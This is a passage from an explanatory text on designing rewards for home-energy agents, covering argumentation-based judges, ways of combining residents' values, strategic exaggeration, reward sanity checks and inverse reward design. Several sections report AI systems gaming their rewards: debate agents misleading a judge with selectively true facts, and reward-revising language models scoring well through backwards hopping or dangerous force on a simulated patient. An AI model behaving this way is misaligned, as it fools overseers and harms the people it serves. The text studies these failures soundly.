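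The choice of λ matters because an agent could in principle score more by winning debates than by keeping the patient alive. An average stay in the data lasts 13 decisions. With λ at 0.5 and ignoring discounting, winning 13 debates is worth 32.5 points, while the difference between survival and death is worth 15. The estimates show no sign that the agent gave up survival for debate wins, probably because the judge had learned to favour what clinicians did, and clinicians were trying to keep patients alive. With a judge that had different preferences, the agent might do so.

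Sukovic and Radanovic warn that real human judges could suffer from *belief bias*, the tendency to find an argument strong because its conclusion seems plausible. Time pressure makes this worse, and people who label data often work under it. They also point out that they assumed a single preference, the clinician's decision, whereas several raters would disagree. The assumption is also crude because just over 6% of the patients died, and the method counts the treatments they received as the best ones available.

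Designing a household version would also mean deciding what can count as an argument, a problem that Sukovic and Radanovic mention. Patient features are a convenient choice because the hospital has already recorded them. In the flat, the programs could cite the temperature and the tariff, but they could cite the father's visit only if somebody had entered it in a calendar that the software can read.

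### Arguments with strengths

The judge in the sepsis study weighs the evidence inside a neural network, where nobody can easily read the weights. *Gradual argumentation* makes them explicit by giving each argument in a graph a number. The *initial weight* is how strong an argument is on its own, from 0 to 1. The *acceptability degree* is how strong it is once the other arguments have had their effect. One common formula, the *weighted h-categoriser*, is

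degree of x = initial weight of x / (1 + sum of the degrees of x's attackers)

In the earlier graph, the argument "the building had been short of electricity for several hours" attacks the argument "the building consumed more than the average". Suppose the argument about consumption has an initial weight of 0.9 and the argument about the shortage has 0.8. Nothing attacks the argument about the shortage, so its degree is also 0.8. The degree of the argument about consumption is 0.9 / (1 + 0.8), or 0.5.

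In AJAR, an argument is either accepted or not, so the excuse would have cancelled the complaint. Under this formula, a single attacking argument can at most halve another argument's strength, so a flat with a perfect excuse would still keep half the blame. Some residents might think that fair, but a designer should ask them before choosing the formula.

Somebody has to supply the initial weights, but Oren and Yun (2026), in *Bounding Acceptability Degrees and Eliciting Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, argue that people struggle to give exact numbers and confuse the initial weight with the final degree. For the second claim, they cite a 2010 experiment by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, in which people gave a lower strength to an argument that had an attacker, even though a third argument defended it. Oren and Yun infer that people were reporting final degrees. The result suggests this,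 but the experiment didn't directly test what people mean when asked how strong an argument is.

The confusion makes the formula count an attack twice. Suppose the resident already knows about the shortage and takes the excuse into account when she rates the complaint's strength at 0.5. If the designer enters 0.5 as the initial weight, the formula reduces it again, to 0.5 / 1.8, or 0.28. The correct initial weight is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Asking about the complaint before mentioning the excuse might help, but Oren and Yun note that the order of the questions can bias the answers, since each argument makes people think about the others.

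One solution is to ask for final degrees, accept ranges instead of exact numbers, and work back to the initial weights. Some final degrees can't occur together, though. If the resident puts the excuse between 0.8 and 1, the complaint can't end up above 1 / 1.8, or 0.56, whatever its initial weight. If she puts the complaint between 0.5 and 0.7, the software can lower the top of that range to 0.56 without losing any possible answer. If she puts it at 0.7 or more, no initial weights fit, and the software has to propose a change. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (Oren and Yun, 2025) describes one way to do this, which lowers the minimum of every range in steps until a solution exists. If changes to either argument are equally undesirable, the minimum for the excuse falls from 0.8 to 0.69 and the minimum for the complaint from 0.7 to 0.59.

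They tested such repairs on 40 random graphs of each size from 4 to 14 arguments, with random ranges chosen to be impossible. A slower method, which tries changing every subset of the arguments, found smaller repairs under the h-categoriser, but it takes too long on large graphs. The tests show that the software can repair impossible answers, but because no people took part, they can't show whether a resident would recognise the repaired numbers as her own view.

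Oren and Yun call impossible answers "irrational", but the formula may be at fault. The resident may think that a shortage excuses very little. Another formula in the 2025 paper, which gives more importance to the number of attackers, would limit the complaint to 0.36 in the same situation, so an answer of 0.5 is acceptable under one formula and irrational under the other. Oren and Yun suggest collecting people's ranges and seeing which formula makes the fewest of them impossible. A designer could do that with a few residents before asking the rest.

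### Getting strengths from an order of importance

In *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026), users put the arguments in order of importance instead of giving their strengths. They may mark one argument as much more important than the next. A program turns the order into initial weights, which the paper calls base scores.

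In their example, a robot feeding someone who can't eat without help must choose between a slow and a fast pace. Two of the six arguments concern safety, such as the risk of swallowing problems when eating fast. Two concern relaxation and two enjoyment, including the time left to spend with a visiting niece. The user ranks safety much higher than relaxation, and relaxation higher than enjoyment. The designers set the top weight to 0.8 and the bottom weight to 0.2, and the user confirms that "much higher" should count as three ordinary steps. The 0.6 between the two weights is therefore divided into four steps of 0.15, which gives 0.8 for safety, 0.35 for relaxation and 0.2 for enjoyment. The slow pace wins by 0.54 to 0.40. If all six arguments had a weight of 0.5, the fast pace would have won very narrowly.

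Ranking is easier than inventing numbers, and little information is lost if people's numbers mostly reflect an order anyway, as some of the research on weights suggests. But the user supplied only the order, so the designers had to choose the weights, and they decided that the top argument should weigh four times as much as the bottom one.

Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of orders and settings and compared the decisions under three formulas. Two of the formulas agreed in at least 96% of cases, but the third agreed with them in only 81% to 85%. Under the third formula, a very strong attacker can reduce its target almost to zero, while under one of the others it can only halve it. This difference is the earlier question about the excuse, and it changed the decision in roughly one in six of these tests. In the worked examples, the order of importance mattered more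 than the settings, although Civit and colleagues say the settings sometimes reversed the choice.

The orders were random or written by the researchers, and a user study is planned but not yet done. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) likewise describes setting initial strengths as critical but underexplored, with most earlier work limited to small, hand-built graphs. Neither Oren and Yun nor Civit and colleagues trained a learning system on the resulting strengths, so it is unclear how an agent would exploit them.

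### What reasons add to a choice

Suppose the resident picks an evening that was warmer and quieter than the alternative, and on which her father visited. Any of these differences could explain her choice. A designer who has only comparisons must show her more pairs that differ in one respect at a time, and can do so only for features that somebody has recorded. If she says "because my father was there", the designer learns her reason immediately. She may also name a feature missing from the data, which no number of comparisons could reveal.

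Neither of the learning methods above tests this advantage, because no person gave reasons in either. The arguments in the maze were recordings of the agent, and software selected the medical evidence. Kwon and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, because their language model judged less accurately without the explanation attached to its example. However, the researchers had written most of the explanations.

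Asking for a reason after every choice would exhaust people. In argument-based machine learning, they explain only the cases that matter most. In *Elicitation of neurological knowledge with argument-based machine learning*, neurologists helped build a program that distinguishes three types of tremor, and explained only critical cases that the program couldn't handle. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, a position paper, argues that experts can't supply all the relevant knowledge before seeing what a program has learned. Asking a grid engineer only about the choices that a fitted reward predicts badly applies the same idea.

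### Whether a persuasive reason is correct

The sepsis study shows that a program can mislead a judge using only true facts. The judge picked the recorded treatment nearly 90% of the time when a program argued for it, but picked the wrong one 62% of the time when a skilled opponent faced a weak advocate. An electricity company's software could likewise defend a cold evening by accurately citing the low bill, the small purchases from the grid and the neighbours' comfort, while leaving out that an elderly man was shivering. The best argument for debate is that an opponent can supply the missing fact, but this works only if the fact is in the data. Even the programs trained by debating lost about 15% of the time.

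The way to check a reason depends on whether it is a factual claim or a value judgement. If a grid engineer says that charging at three prevents an overload at six, the designer can test this in a simulation. If the resident says that her father's comfort is worth an extra €4, a simulation can't show whether she is right, so the designer can only check whether she stands by that reason in other cases.

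*Automated Feedback Generation* describes software that does something similar for students learning to interpret financial statements. When a student gives a reason, the software responds with counter-examples, a score for the quality of the argument and hints for improving it. A similar program could search the resident's earlier choices for an evening when her father visited and she still picked the colder option. When shown that evening, she might withdraw her reason, or she might keep it because she remembers that he had gone home by seven.

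## Combining values and people that disagree

Once a judge has scored each value, or an algorithm has fitted a reward model to each resident, the designer has several numbers for the same hour, but most learning algorithms accept only one. The numbers can conflict for two reasons. One household may want both a low bill and little pollution when these require different actions, or two households may each know what they want but want different things from the same micro-grid. The same arithmetic can handle both cases, but a resident who accepts a higher bill for cleaner power is trading one thing she cares about for another, while a formula that makes a trade between households leaves one worse off to benefit another.

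### Several values in one reward

Suppose AJAR's judges give a building 0.1 for environmental sustainability, 0.8 for affordability and 0.9 for security of supply. In *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, Chaput compares three rules for turning such scores into one reward:

- **Average:** 0.6.
- **Minimum:** 0.1, the lowest score.
- **Weighted random:** one of the three scores, drawn by lot, with low scores more likely to come up.

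The weighted random rule draws each score f with probability 1 − f, divided by the sum of 1 − f over all the values. For the scores 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, 1 − f is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. The rule therefore picks 0.1 in 75% of draws, 0.8 in 17% and 0.9 in 8%, for an expected reward of about 0.28.

A learning agent responds to how the reward changes when its behaviour does:

| Scores | Average | Minimum | Weighted random (expected) |
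|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 (the worst score improves) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 1.0 (the best score improves) | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaging the values rewards both improvements equally, so an agent can perfect the easy values and permanently neglect sustainability. Using the minimum prevents this because the agent has to improve its weakest value until another becomes the weakest. Chaput bases this approach on the Aristotelian principle of choosing the action whose worst consequence is the least immoral.

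Using the minimum score as the reward fails when one score can't rise. Suppose an engineer writes the sustainability graph's limits in kilowatt-hours, but the simulator reports watt-hours. Four arguments against the building are then true almost regardless of what the building does. If the graph has one argument in the building's favour, AJAR's simplest formula gives at most 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. As long as the other scores stay above 0.2, the reward is 0.2 whether the agent halves the bill or doubles it, so the agent learns nothing about bills. An engineer can look for this fault by training an agent on each value alone and checking how high the score gets.

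Chaput introduced the weighted random rule to get around the problem, because it occasionally uses one of the other scores as the reward. But as the third row of the table shows, improving the best score from 0.9 to 1 lowers the expected reward, because the rule draws higher scores less often. If sustainability is stuck at 0.2 and the agent controls the other two scores, it earns the most on average by keeping both at about 0.7. If it raises both to 1, the rule never draws them and the reward is always 0.2.

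In Chaput's simulations, agents scored above 0.9 with every rule. Under the minimum rule, even the least satisfied value therefore averaged more than 0.9, so the four graphs can hardly have conflicted. This makes the simulations weak evidence about which rule handles conflict best.

Chaput also mentions *leximin*, which compares the lowest scores first and moves on to the second lowest if those are equal. An agent that can't raise its lowest score could still gain by improving the others. But leximin only ranks outcomes, so a designer would have to adapt it for an algorithm that needs a number.

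### Leaving the conflict to each user

All these rules settle conflicts in advance and hide them from the agent. An average gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 the same reward as 1 and 0, although the first is an even compromise and the second sacrifices one value completely. In the next chapter of his thesis, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput instead keeps a separate reward for each value and lets each user decide the hard cases. The method has four steps:

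1. During training, the agent learns a separate estimate of each action's long-term worth for each value. It explores in five ways, one giving the four values equal weight and the others each giving 90% of the weight to one value. The weights guide only this search.
2. A program divides each estimate by what it would have been if every reward had been perfect. An estimate of 6 counts as 86% if the maximum was 7, but only 55% if it was 11.
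3. The user sets a threshold for each value, such as 80% for sustainability and 75% for affordability. If at least one action meets all her thresholds, the agent picks one without asking.
4. If no action does, the situation is a *dilemma*. The program drops any action that another one matches or beats on every value, removes near-duplicates, and shows her the rest. She picks one and sets the circumstances in which her choice should apply again, such as at night with the battery less than half full.

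Chaput first tried to define a dilemma without thresholds, as any situation where no single action was best on every value. Under this definition, every situation was a dilemma. For example, an action scoring 0.9 on all four values isn't best on every value if another scores 0.900001 on the first and 0 on the others. He also tried using software to group similar dilemmas, but one attempt still left 1,826 groups in 10,000 steps, far too many to ask anyone about.

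*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin) also lets users join thresholds with "or". For example, a resident could accept either at least 60% for both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% for ecology and 50% for well-being.

The thesis experiment had one user, Chaput himself, because he lacked the time and resources to recruit a panel of lay people. Over 10,000 simulated hours, or nearly 14 months, the agent asked him 42 questions, most of them in the first 50 hours. For each question, the program cut a list of 8 to 25 actions down to between two and six. Every hour counted as a dilemma, and Chaput suspects that he set his thresholds too high. In the other 9,958 hours, the agent repeated his earlier choices, and his third answer covered about 800 of those hours. Chaput counted how often the agent asked, but he didn't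 check whether he would have made the same choices in the hours when it didn't ask.

A tenant might also find the questions hard. Each one requires a lower and an upper limit for each of eleven observations, or 22 settings in total. Chaput calls the interface "most certainly confusing for lay users" and points out that nobody wants to get up at three in the morning to settle a dilemma. He also designed three artificial users, including an ecologist who supports sustainability as long as her comfort stays above a certain level, but the chapter's results cover only his own session.

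Thresholds have one safety advantage over weights. If a resident sets them too high, the agent asks too many questions, whereas badly chosen weights lead directly to behaviour she didn't want. Thresholds that are too low are riskier, because the agent then settles conflicts she would have wanted to see.

This method settles conflicts within one household but not between households. If a resident sets her threshold for inclusiveness to 0%, her agent ignores how comfort is shared, and her neighbours are worse off.

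### Three residents and one shortage

In the earlier example of the micro-grid's shortage on a January evening, the agents could follow any of three rules. Three residents, including the woman whose elderly father visits, score each rule from 0 to 10.

| | Share equally | Protect the greatest need | Keep what you stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Teacher | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Daughter | 2 | 10 | 0 |
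| **Average reward** | **5** | **7** | **1** |
| **Borda points** | **5** | **4** | **0** |

*Borda voting* uses only the order of each person's preferences. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0. Here sharing equally wins by 5 points to 4, because two of the three residents rank it first. Averaging favors protecting the greatest need, because the daughter gains 8 points from that rule while the other two lose 1 each. The Pittsburgh food study combined its participants' models in a way similar to Borda voting.

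Borda voting counts the daughter's 8-point gap the same as the tenant's 1-point gap, which is unfair if her father's health is at stake. The result also depends on which options are listed, so whoever writes the list can influence it. Suppose somebody adds two slight variants of "protect the greatest need", and all three residents rank these just below the original. First place is now worth 4 points, and the original beats sharing equally by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind.

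### What averaging assumes

Averaging people's scores works only if a point means the same for everyone. Suppose the teacher uses a scale from 0 to 100 and answers 60, 50 and 20. Her preferences haven't changed, and an agent trained on her reward alone would behave as before. But when her scores are added to the others', sharing equally now beats protecting the greatest need, 69 points to 66.

The usual fix is to rescale each person's answers so that their best option scores 1 and their worst scores 0. Protecting the greatest need then wins again, by 2.58 to 2.20. But if the designer removes "keep what you stored", which nobody wanted, each resident's second choice becomes their worst and drops to 0. Sharing equally now wins by 2 to 1. Rescaling also assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so a resident who hardly cares has as much influence as one whose father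 may fall ill.

Reward models fitted to people's choices have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Random mistakes shrink the inferred differences in reward between options, so a tired resident who gets 15% of her answers wrong can have little more than half as much influence on the average as a neighbour who has the same preferences but answers carefully.

Using money as the common unit gives more weight to rich households. A rich household may offer €8 to avoid a cold hour and a poor one €2, only because the rich one has more money. Counting cold hours avoids this, but treats an hour at 17°C as equally bad for a healthy student and a frail old man. Any unit the designer picks will favour somebody, so the residents need to know what it is and have a chance to object.

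Averaging can also erase a minority's preference even when everyone uses the same scale. Suppose 12 of the 20 households prefer equal sharing by one point, and the other 8 prefer to protect the greatest need by one point. The average favours equal sharing by 0.2 points. An agent trained to maximise it will share equally on each of 30 short evenings, so the 8 households have 40% of the influence on the reward but never get the division they prefer. Giving each household its own reward model, as Blair and colleagues did with their participants, preserves the disagreement until a designer averages the models.

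One remedy is to take turns, with the agents protecting the greatest need on 12 of the 30 evenings. Taking turns suits disagreements about comfort better than those about safety. Another remedy is to maximise the reward of the worst-off household, but a household that nothing can satisfy blocks learning, as a stuck value does. This approach also gives people a reason to exaggerate how badly off they are.

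### Settling the conflict by argument

Arguments can settle some conflicts without putting people's values on a common scale. A single resident can prevail over nineteen if nobody can rebut her reason, and people can see why they lost. The *Jiminy advisor* applies this idea to stakeholders who disagree. They can't be available for every decision, so each supplies *norms* (rules about what should happen) in advance.

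Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, work through the case of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. There are five arguments:

- **Parents:** tell us, but not the police.
- **Law:** this is illegal, so call the police.
- **Manufacturer:** don't report customers unless the law requires it.
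- **Teenager:** if it's for medical use, you can't conclude that it's illegal.
- **Sensors:** it's recreational.

The sensors' argument defeats the teenager's. That leaves the law's argument on one side and the parents' and manufacturer's arguments on the other. Each side's arguments can counter the other's attacks, so the attacks alone don't decide the matter. The program breaks the tie by comparing the values behind each side, using a ranking that puts legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good service to customers and health.

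The outcome still depends on how the program compares two sets of values. Under one principle, a side wins if, for each of the other side's values, it has one at least as important. The law's side wins because nothing outranks legality, and the home calls the police. If responsibility had ranked above legality, this principle would have favoured the parents. Another principle in effect compares each side's least important value, which is health for both, so they remain tied.

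The order of values therefore decides the case, and Liao and colleagues take that order as given. They suggest that choosing it may require a further layer of argument. They also point out that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage. The 2019 paper presents a design with this worked example and reports no implementation or test with stakeholders.

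*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes an advisor that ranks stakeholders only as a last resort. The advisor first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments resolve the conflict. If not, it combines their norms, because one stakeholder may know something that another's rule depends on. For example, the manufacturer's rule has an exception for reports that the law requires, and only the legal norms show whether it applies. If the conflict remains, the advisor uses rules that say which stakeholder takes priority in which context. The paper mainly contributes formal models, supported by proofs. Somebody still has to write the priority rules, which decide the cases where people disagree most.

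*Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, 2026) describes a similar approach for robots that assigns strengths to the arguments. It handles cases such as a caregiver who wants a patient to exercise more and a patient who resists. The program builds one graph from both people's arguments, their reasons and the robot's observations, and the final strengths of the arguments determine what the robot does. Anyone can add or change an argument without retraining the system.

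Civit reports a theoretical check and one use case, in which a robot assesses frailty in older adults. The user studies and the parts that would question people and explain decisions to them remain future work. The problem of scales also arises here, because if the program gives each person's most important argument the same top weight, it would treat the caregiver's strongest concern as equal in importance to the patient's.

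The Jiminy advisor and the robot framework both choose an action when a decision comes up, but neither produces a reward for a system to learn from. Using them in the neighbourhood would mean either consulting them every hour or converting their verdicts into numerical rewards, as AJAR does.

### When exaggeration pays

The three residents have answered honestly so far, but averaging gives the tenant a reason to exaggerate. If she scores equal sharing 10 and the other two rules 0, equal sharing wins by a total of 18 to 15, and she gets the rule she values at 7 instead of the one she values at 6. The daughter can't reverse this, because she has already given her favourite the maximum, and lowering her score for equal sharing to 0 only narrows the totals to 16 to 15. If everyone gives their favourite 10 and the rest 0, averaging just counts first choices and no longer reflects how much people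 care.

Asking for comparisons doesn't prevent exaggeration. A resident who would honestly pick the warmer evening 8 times in 10 can pick it 99 times in 100, which raises the inferred difference from 1.39 to 4.60. Borda voting limits exaggeration but still rewards some false answers. For example, if the daughter ranks equal sharing last, below the rule she likes least, equal sharing loses a point and ties with her favourite.

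For a single number, the median resists this kind of pressure. In the earlier battery reserve example, the average answer is 32.5%, but it rises to 42.5% if the five households that asked for 60% all say 100%. The median stays at 30%, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly they feel, even if they have good reason.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning from several people's feedback involves a similar trade-off. A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by answering falsely. The paper shows that existing methods aren't strategyproof, including some designed for people who disagree, and that even one dishonest person can make the result arbitrarily bad for the group. But in the worst case, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy,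 where k is the number of people giving feedback.

A method that gives people no reason to lie can lose most of the possible benefit. Suppose each of 20 households likes a compromise almost as much as its own favourite rule, and gets nothing from any other household's favourite. If the designer picks one household at random and lets it decide, no household has a reason to lie about its preferences. But only the chosen household benefits, so the total benefit is about a twentieth of what the compromise would have brought.

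Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses medians of the weights estimated for each person. It is approximately strategyproof, and its result approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and answers grow, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. This guarantee is therefore more useful for a town than for a street of 20 households.

### Which choices need authority

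Engineers can use simulation or mathematics to find out whether a score is stuck, whether some action would satisfy everyone, and how far one household could shift the result by exaggerating. They can't use these methods to determine whether a low bill may make up for pollution, how much a cold hour should count in different homes, or how many votes the school gets. Someone with the right to decide for the people affected has to make those choices, and different people may have the right to make different ones.

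Chaput asks whether designers should set the priorities between values for everyone or let users set their own, and whether users should be able to make their agents ignore a value. One sensible approach is to divide these decisions according to who bears the consequences. A resident could choose how to balance her comfort against her bill, while the residents together would set a minimum for inclusiveness that no household could lower. Liao and colleagues similarly suggest that users might rank the values themselves when a system can't do serious harm. Otherwise, they expect certification authorities to provide the ranking.

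Someone also has to approve the list of options, the common scale and the rule for breaking ties. Each of these can change which option wins, even though all three can look like technical settings. The residents should agree on them before anyone submits scores, because afterwards everyone can work out which choices favour them.

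## Testing the reward on behaviour and revising it

Once the residents have agreed on a scale and a tie-breaking rule, the engineers can calculate a reward for every hour, but they still don't know what an agent will do to earn it. Training an agent is the fullest test, but it is slow. Working out the reward by hand for a few imaginary cases reveals some faults sooner.

### Checks before training

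Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight "sanity checks" for reward functions. They tried them on the rewards in 19 research papers about self-driving cars, but each check also has a household version:

| What to look for | How the household's reward could fail |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a method instead of an outcome | It gives points for charging at night, not for a low bill |
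| Cases in the wrong order | A power cut scores higher than an expensive evening |
| Too much or too little risk | It favours saving €2 at a 3% risk of a power cut |
| Loopholes | Hoarding energy and then giving it away earns extra |
| Missing outcomes | Noise from the heating doesn't count |
| Outcomes counted twice | Buying from the grid counts once by itself and again in the bill |
| Tuning by trial and error | An engineer changes the weights to speed up learning |
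| An incomplete description | Nobody has written down the discount factor |

Failing any of the first four checks means that the reward has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

The second check only requires a stakeholder to judge which of two cases is better. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip gets 5 − 4 = 1 point, while a car that stays parked gets 0. The crash scores higher, although almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues were able to make this comparison for nine of the published rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of them.

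Raising the penalty to 10 puts the two cases in the right order, because the crash now scores −5. The third check asks how much risk the reward still allows. A completed trip scores 10, so driving and staying parked score equally when the probability p of completing a trip satisfies

10p − 5(1 − p) = 0

The solution is p = 1/3, or two crashes for every completed trip. Those three trips cover 20 kilometres, so under this reward driving scores higher than staying parked if the car crashes less than once every 10 kilometres. With 1 point per kilometre, the break-even distance between crashes, in kilometres, always equals the penalty. A designer who wants at most one collision per 100,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 100,000, which few people would guess.

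None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for such a driver and still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. A huge crash penalty may teach a system that is just starting to learn not to drive at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or using a small penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

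The same calculation works for the building with medical equipment. Suppose keeping a battery reserve for it costs €2 an evening and prevents power cuts, and the reward function subtracts €50 for each power cut. The agent earns more reward without the reserve unless cuts would happen more than once in 25 evenings. The designer can ask the residents how often they would accept a cut to save €2 an evening. If they say once in ten years, or 3,650 evenings, the penalty has to be €7,300. If they say never, the agent needs a fixed limit instead of a penalty.

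The eight checks can expose a bad reward, but a reward can pass all of them and still be wrong. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure how well a reward matches stakeholders' interests.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Whoever writes a reward has certain situations in mind, and it may be meaningless in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore propose that a system should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what its author wanted, not as the definition. Their method assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they were thinking of:

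P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the resulting behaviour is in those situations, judged by the true reward, and β is how skilled the system assumes the author to be. Suppose she could write either of two rewards, the first leading to behaviour worth 10 to her and the second to behaviour worth 8. The system assumes she is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to write the first if β = 1, and equally likely to write either if β = 0. It then infers which true rewards would explain the one she wrote.

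Suppose the resident and an engineer settle her reward over a series of winter evenings, and it contains nothing about overheating. In July the flat is about to spend two hours at 29°C, and cooling it would cost €1. Taken literally, her reward is −1 for cooling and 0 for doing nothing, so the agent does nothing. But there were no hot evenings in winter, and she would have written the same reward whether she hated heat, didn't mind it or enjoyed it. If a hot hour could be worth −5, 0 or 5 to her, the agent's choices look like this:

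| | Hates heat | Doesn't mind | Enjoys heat | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the flat hot | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Cool it for €1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the average still leaves the flat hot, as it would if it were certain what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent choose the action with the best worst case, so it spends the euro.

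Inverse Reward Design tested its method in a small grid world where the designer wanted a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass, but had never considered lava, which covered 5% of the new maps. A robot that took the reward literally could walk through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions of the task. Both robots did worse when they relied on software that first labelled all ground as dirt, grass or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which led the literal robot astray. The other robot had to reason from behaviour planned on those labels, which is hard to explain with a weighted sum of the raw sensor readings.

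The designer in these experiments was simulated, and the rewards were weighted sums. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. If the resident enjoys the heat, an agent that takes extra trouble to avoid it spoils her evening. The researchers expect uncertainty about the reward to be most useful for deciding what to ask her next.

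### Finding the situations where a reward fails

In inverse reward design, the agent discovers the gap in July, when the flat is already getting hot. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a way to find such gaps during development. The designer writes a reward for one situation, and a program proposes another situation in which that reward may fail. The designer then revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

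In their example, a car has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other vehicles. The program keeps 500 sets of weights that could match what the designer wants, given the rewards written so far. It examines 64 possible road scenes and picks the one where the designer's next reward should narrow down the possibilities most. The chosen scenes tend to be ones where plausible rewards lead to different driving. A household version might skip a mild evening, when every plausible reward has the same result, and show the resident an evening when the price of electricity triples at six o'clock.

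The most revealing scenes sometimes look easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road. Choosing the most crowded scenes worked less well, probably because the designers had already dealt with crowding in earlier revisions.

He and Dragan tested the program on 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards over four rounds, with three ways of choosing scenes and three random starting points. The paper reports a total of 36 reward designs (4 × 3 × 3) but doesn't make clear whether each expert produced 36, for 504 in all, or the whole group did, for an average of fewer than three each.

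The researchers then tried the rewards on new scenes and counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, including rules against collisions, speeding and uncomfortable driving. Rewards developed on the program's scenes led to fewer violations than those developed on random or crowded scenes. However, the car broke none of the rules in some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, including several in which it only just avoided a collision.

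The participants were experts in robotics and wrote numerical weights, so the study can't show that tenants could do the same. But a tenant may not need to write weights, because the program could find the revealing evening and she could say in words what the system should do. He and Dragan also assume that the designer has a realistic collection of possible situations to choose from. The program will never propose a heatwave if the street's simulator doesn't include any.

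### When software does the revising

Language models can also revise the reward code they write, as Gemini did in Behari and colleagues' study. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), the broadest comparison of such methods so far, compares six published methods on simulated robots. In a typical search, a model writes eight rewards, the software trains a policy on each, and the model uses the results to write the next eight. After five rounds, the search has trained 40 policies.

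The REvolve method did best in three of the four groups of tasks, but otherwise no method was consistently best. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices, such as letting the model see its earlier attempts. Only four, all of them simple, clearly helped. A method assembled from a few simple choices ranked above all six published methods.

Extra rounds brought less and less improvement, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the structure of the reward. Revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the *reference reward*, a hand-written reward that comes with each task but is not shown to the model. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the revised reward and the reference reward shrank significantly once and grew significantly ten times.

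To find out whether higher scores meant better behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for *completion*, whether the robot had done the task, and *naturalness*, whether it had done it the way they expected. On clips that both had rated, their rankings correlated at 0.83 for completion (24 clips) and 0.54 for naturalness (17 clips). Neither figure is precise with so few clips, but it makes sense that people agree more easily on whether a robot opened a drawer than on whether it did so naturally.

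Here is how their completion ratings compared with the tasks' own measures of success, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | Correlation between ratings and measure | Average measure | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple moving machines | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Robot caring for a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking or crawling | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

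In the last two rows, the ratings and the measures disagree in opposite directions, for different reasons. The humanoid's measure scored policies too highly. Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward's target, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check whether this was a quirk of machine learning, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored about as well. A model that revises its rewards can therefore raise such a score without making the robot walk properly.

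With the care robot, the raters were too generous. They saw the arm reach the patient and hold a sensible position, but often couldn't tell from the video whether it was touching the right place. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

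An AI judge that rated the same kind of video had similar trouble. On the clips with the highest measured success, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. Some of the success measures were poor, which may explain part of that difference. But the judge also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips.

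The raters were a small and unusual sample, two researchers judging their own project, and all the tasks involved robots. Still, some failures are obvious without a large survey, such as a robot hopping backwards when it should walk. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also predicts that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as these methods get stronger, unless they are also designed to optimise for naturalness.

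### What to show stakeholders

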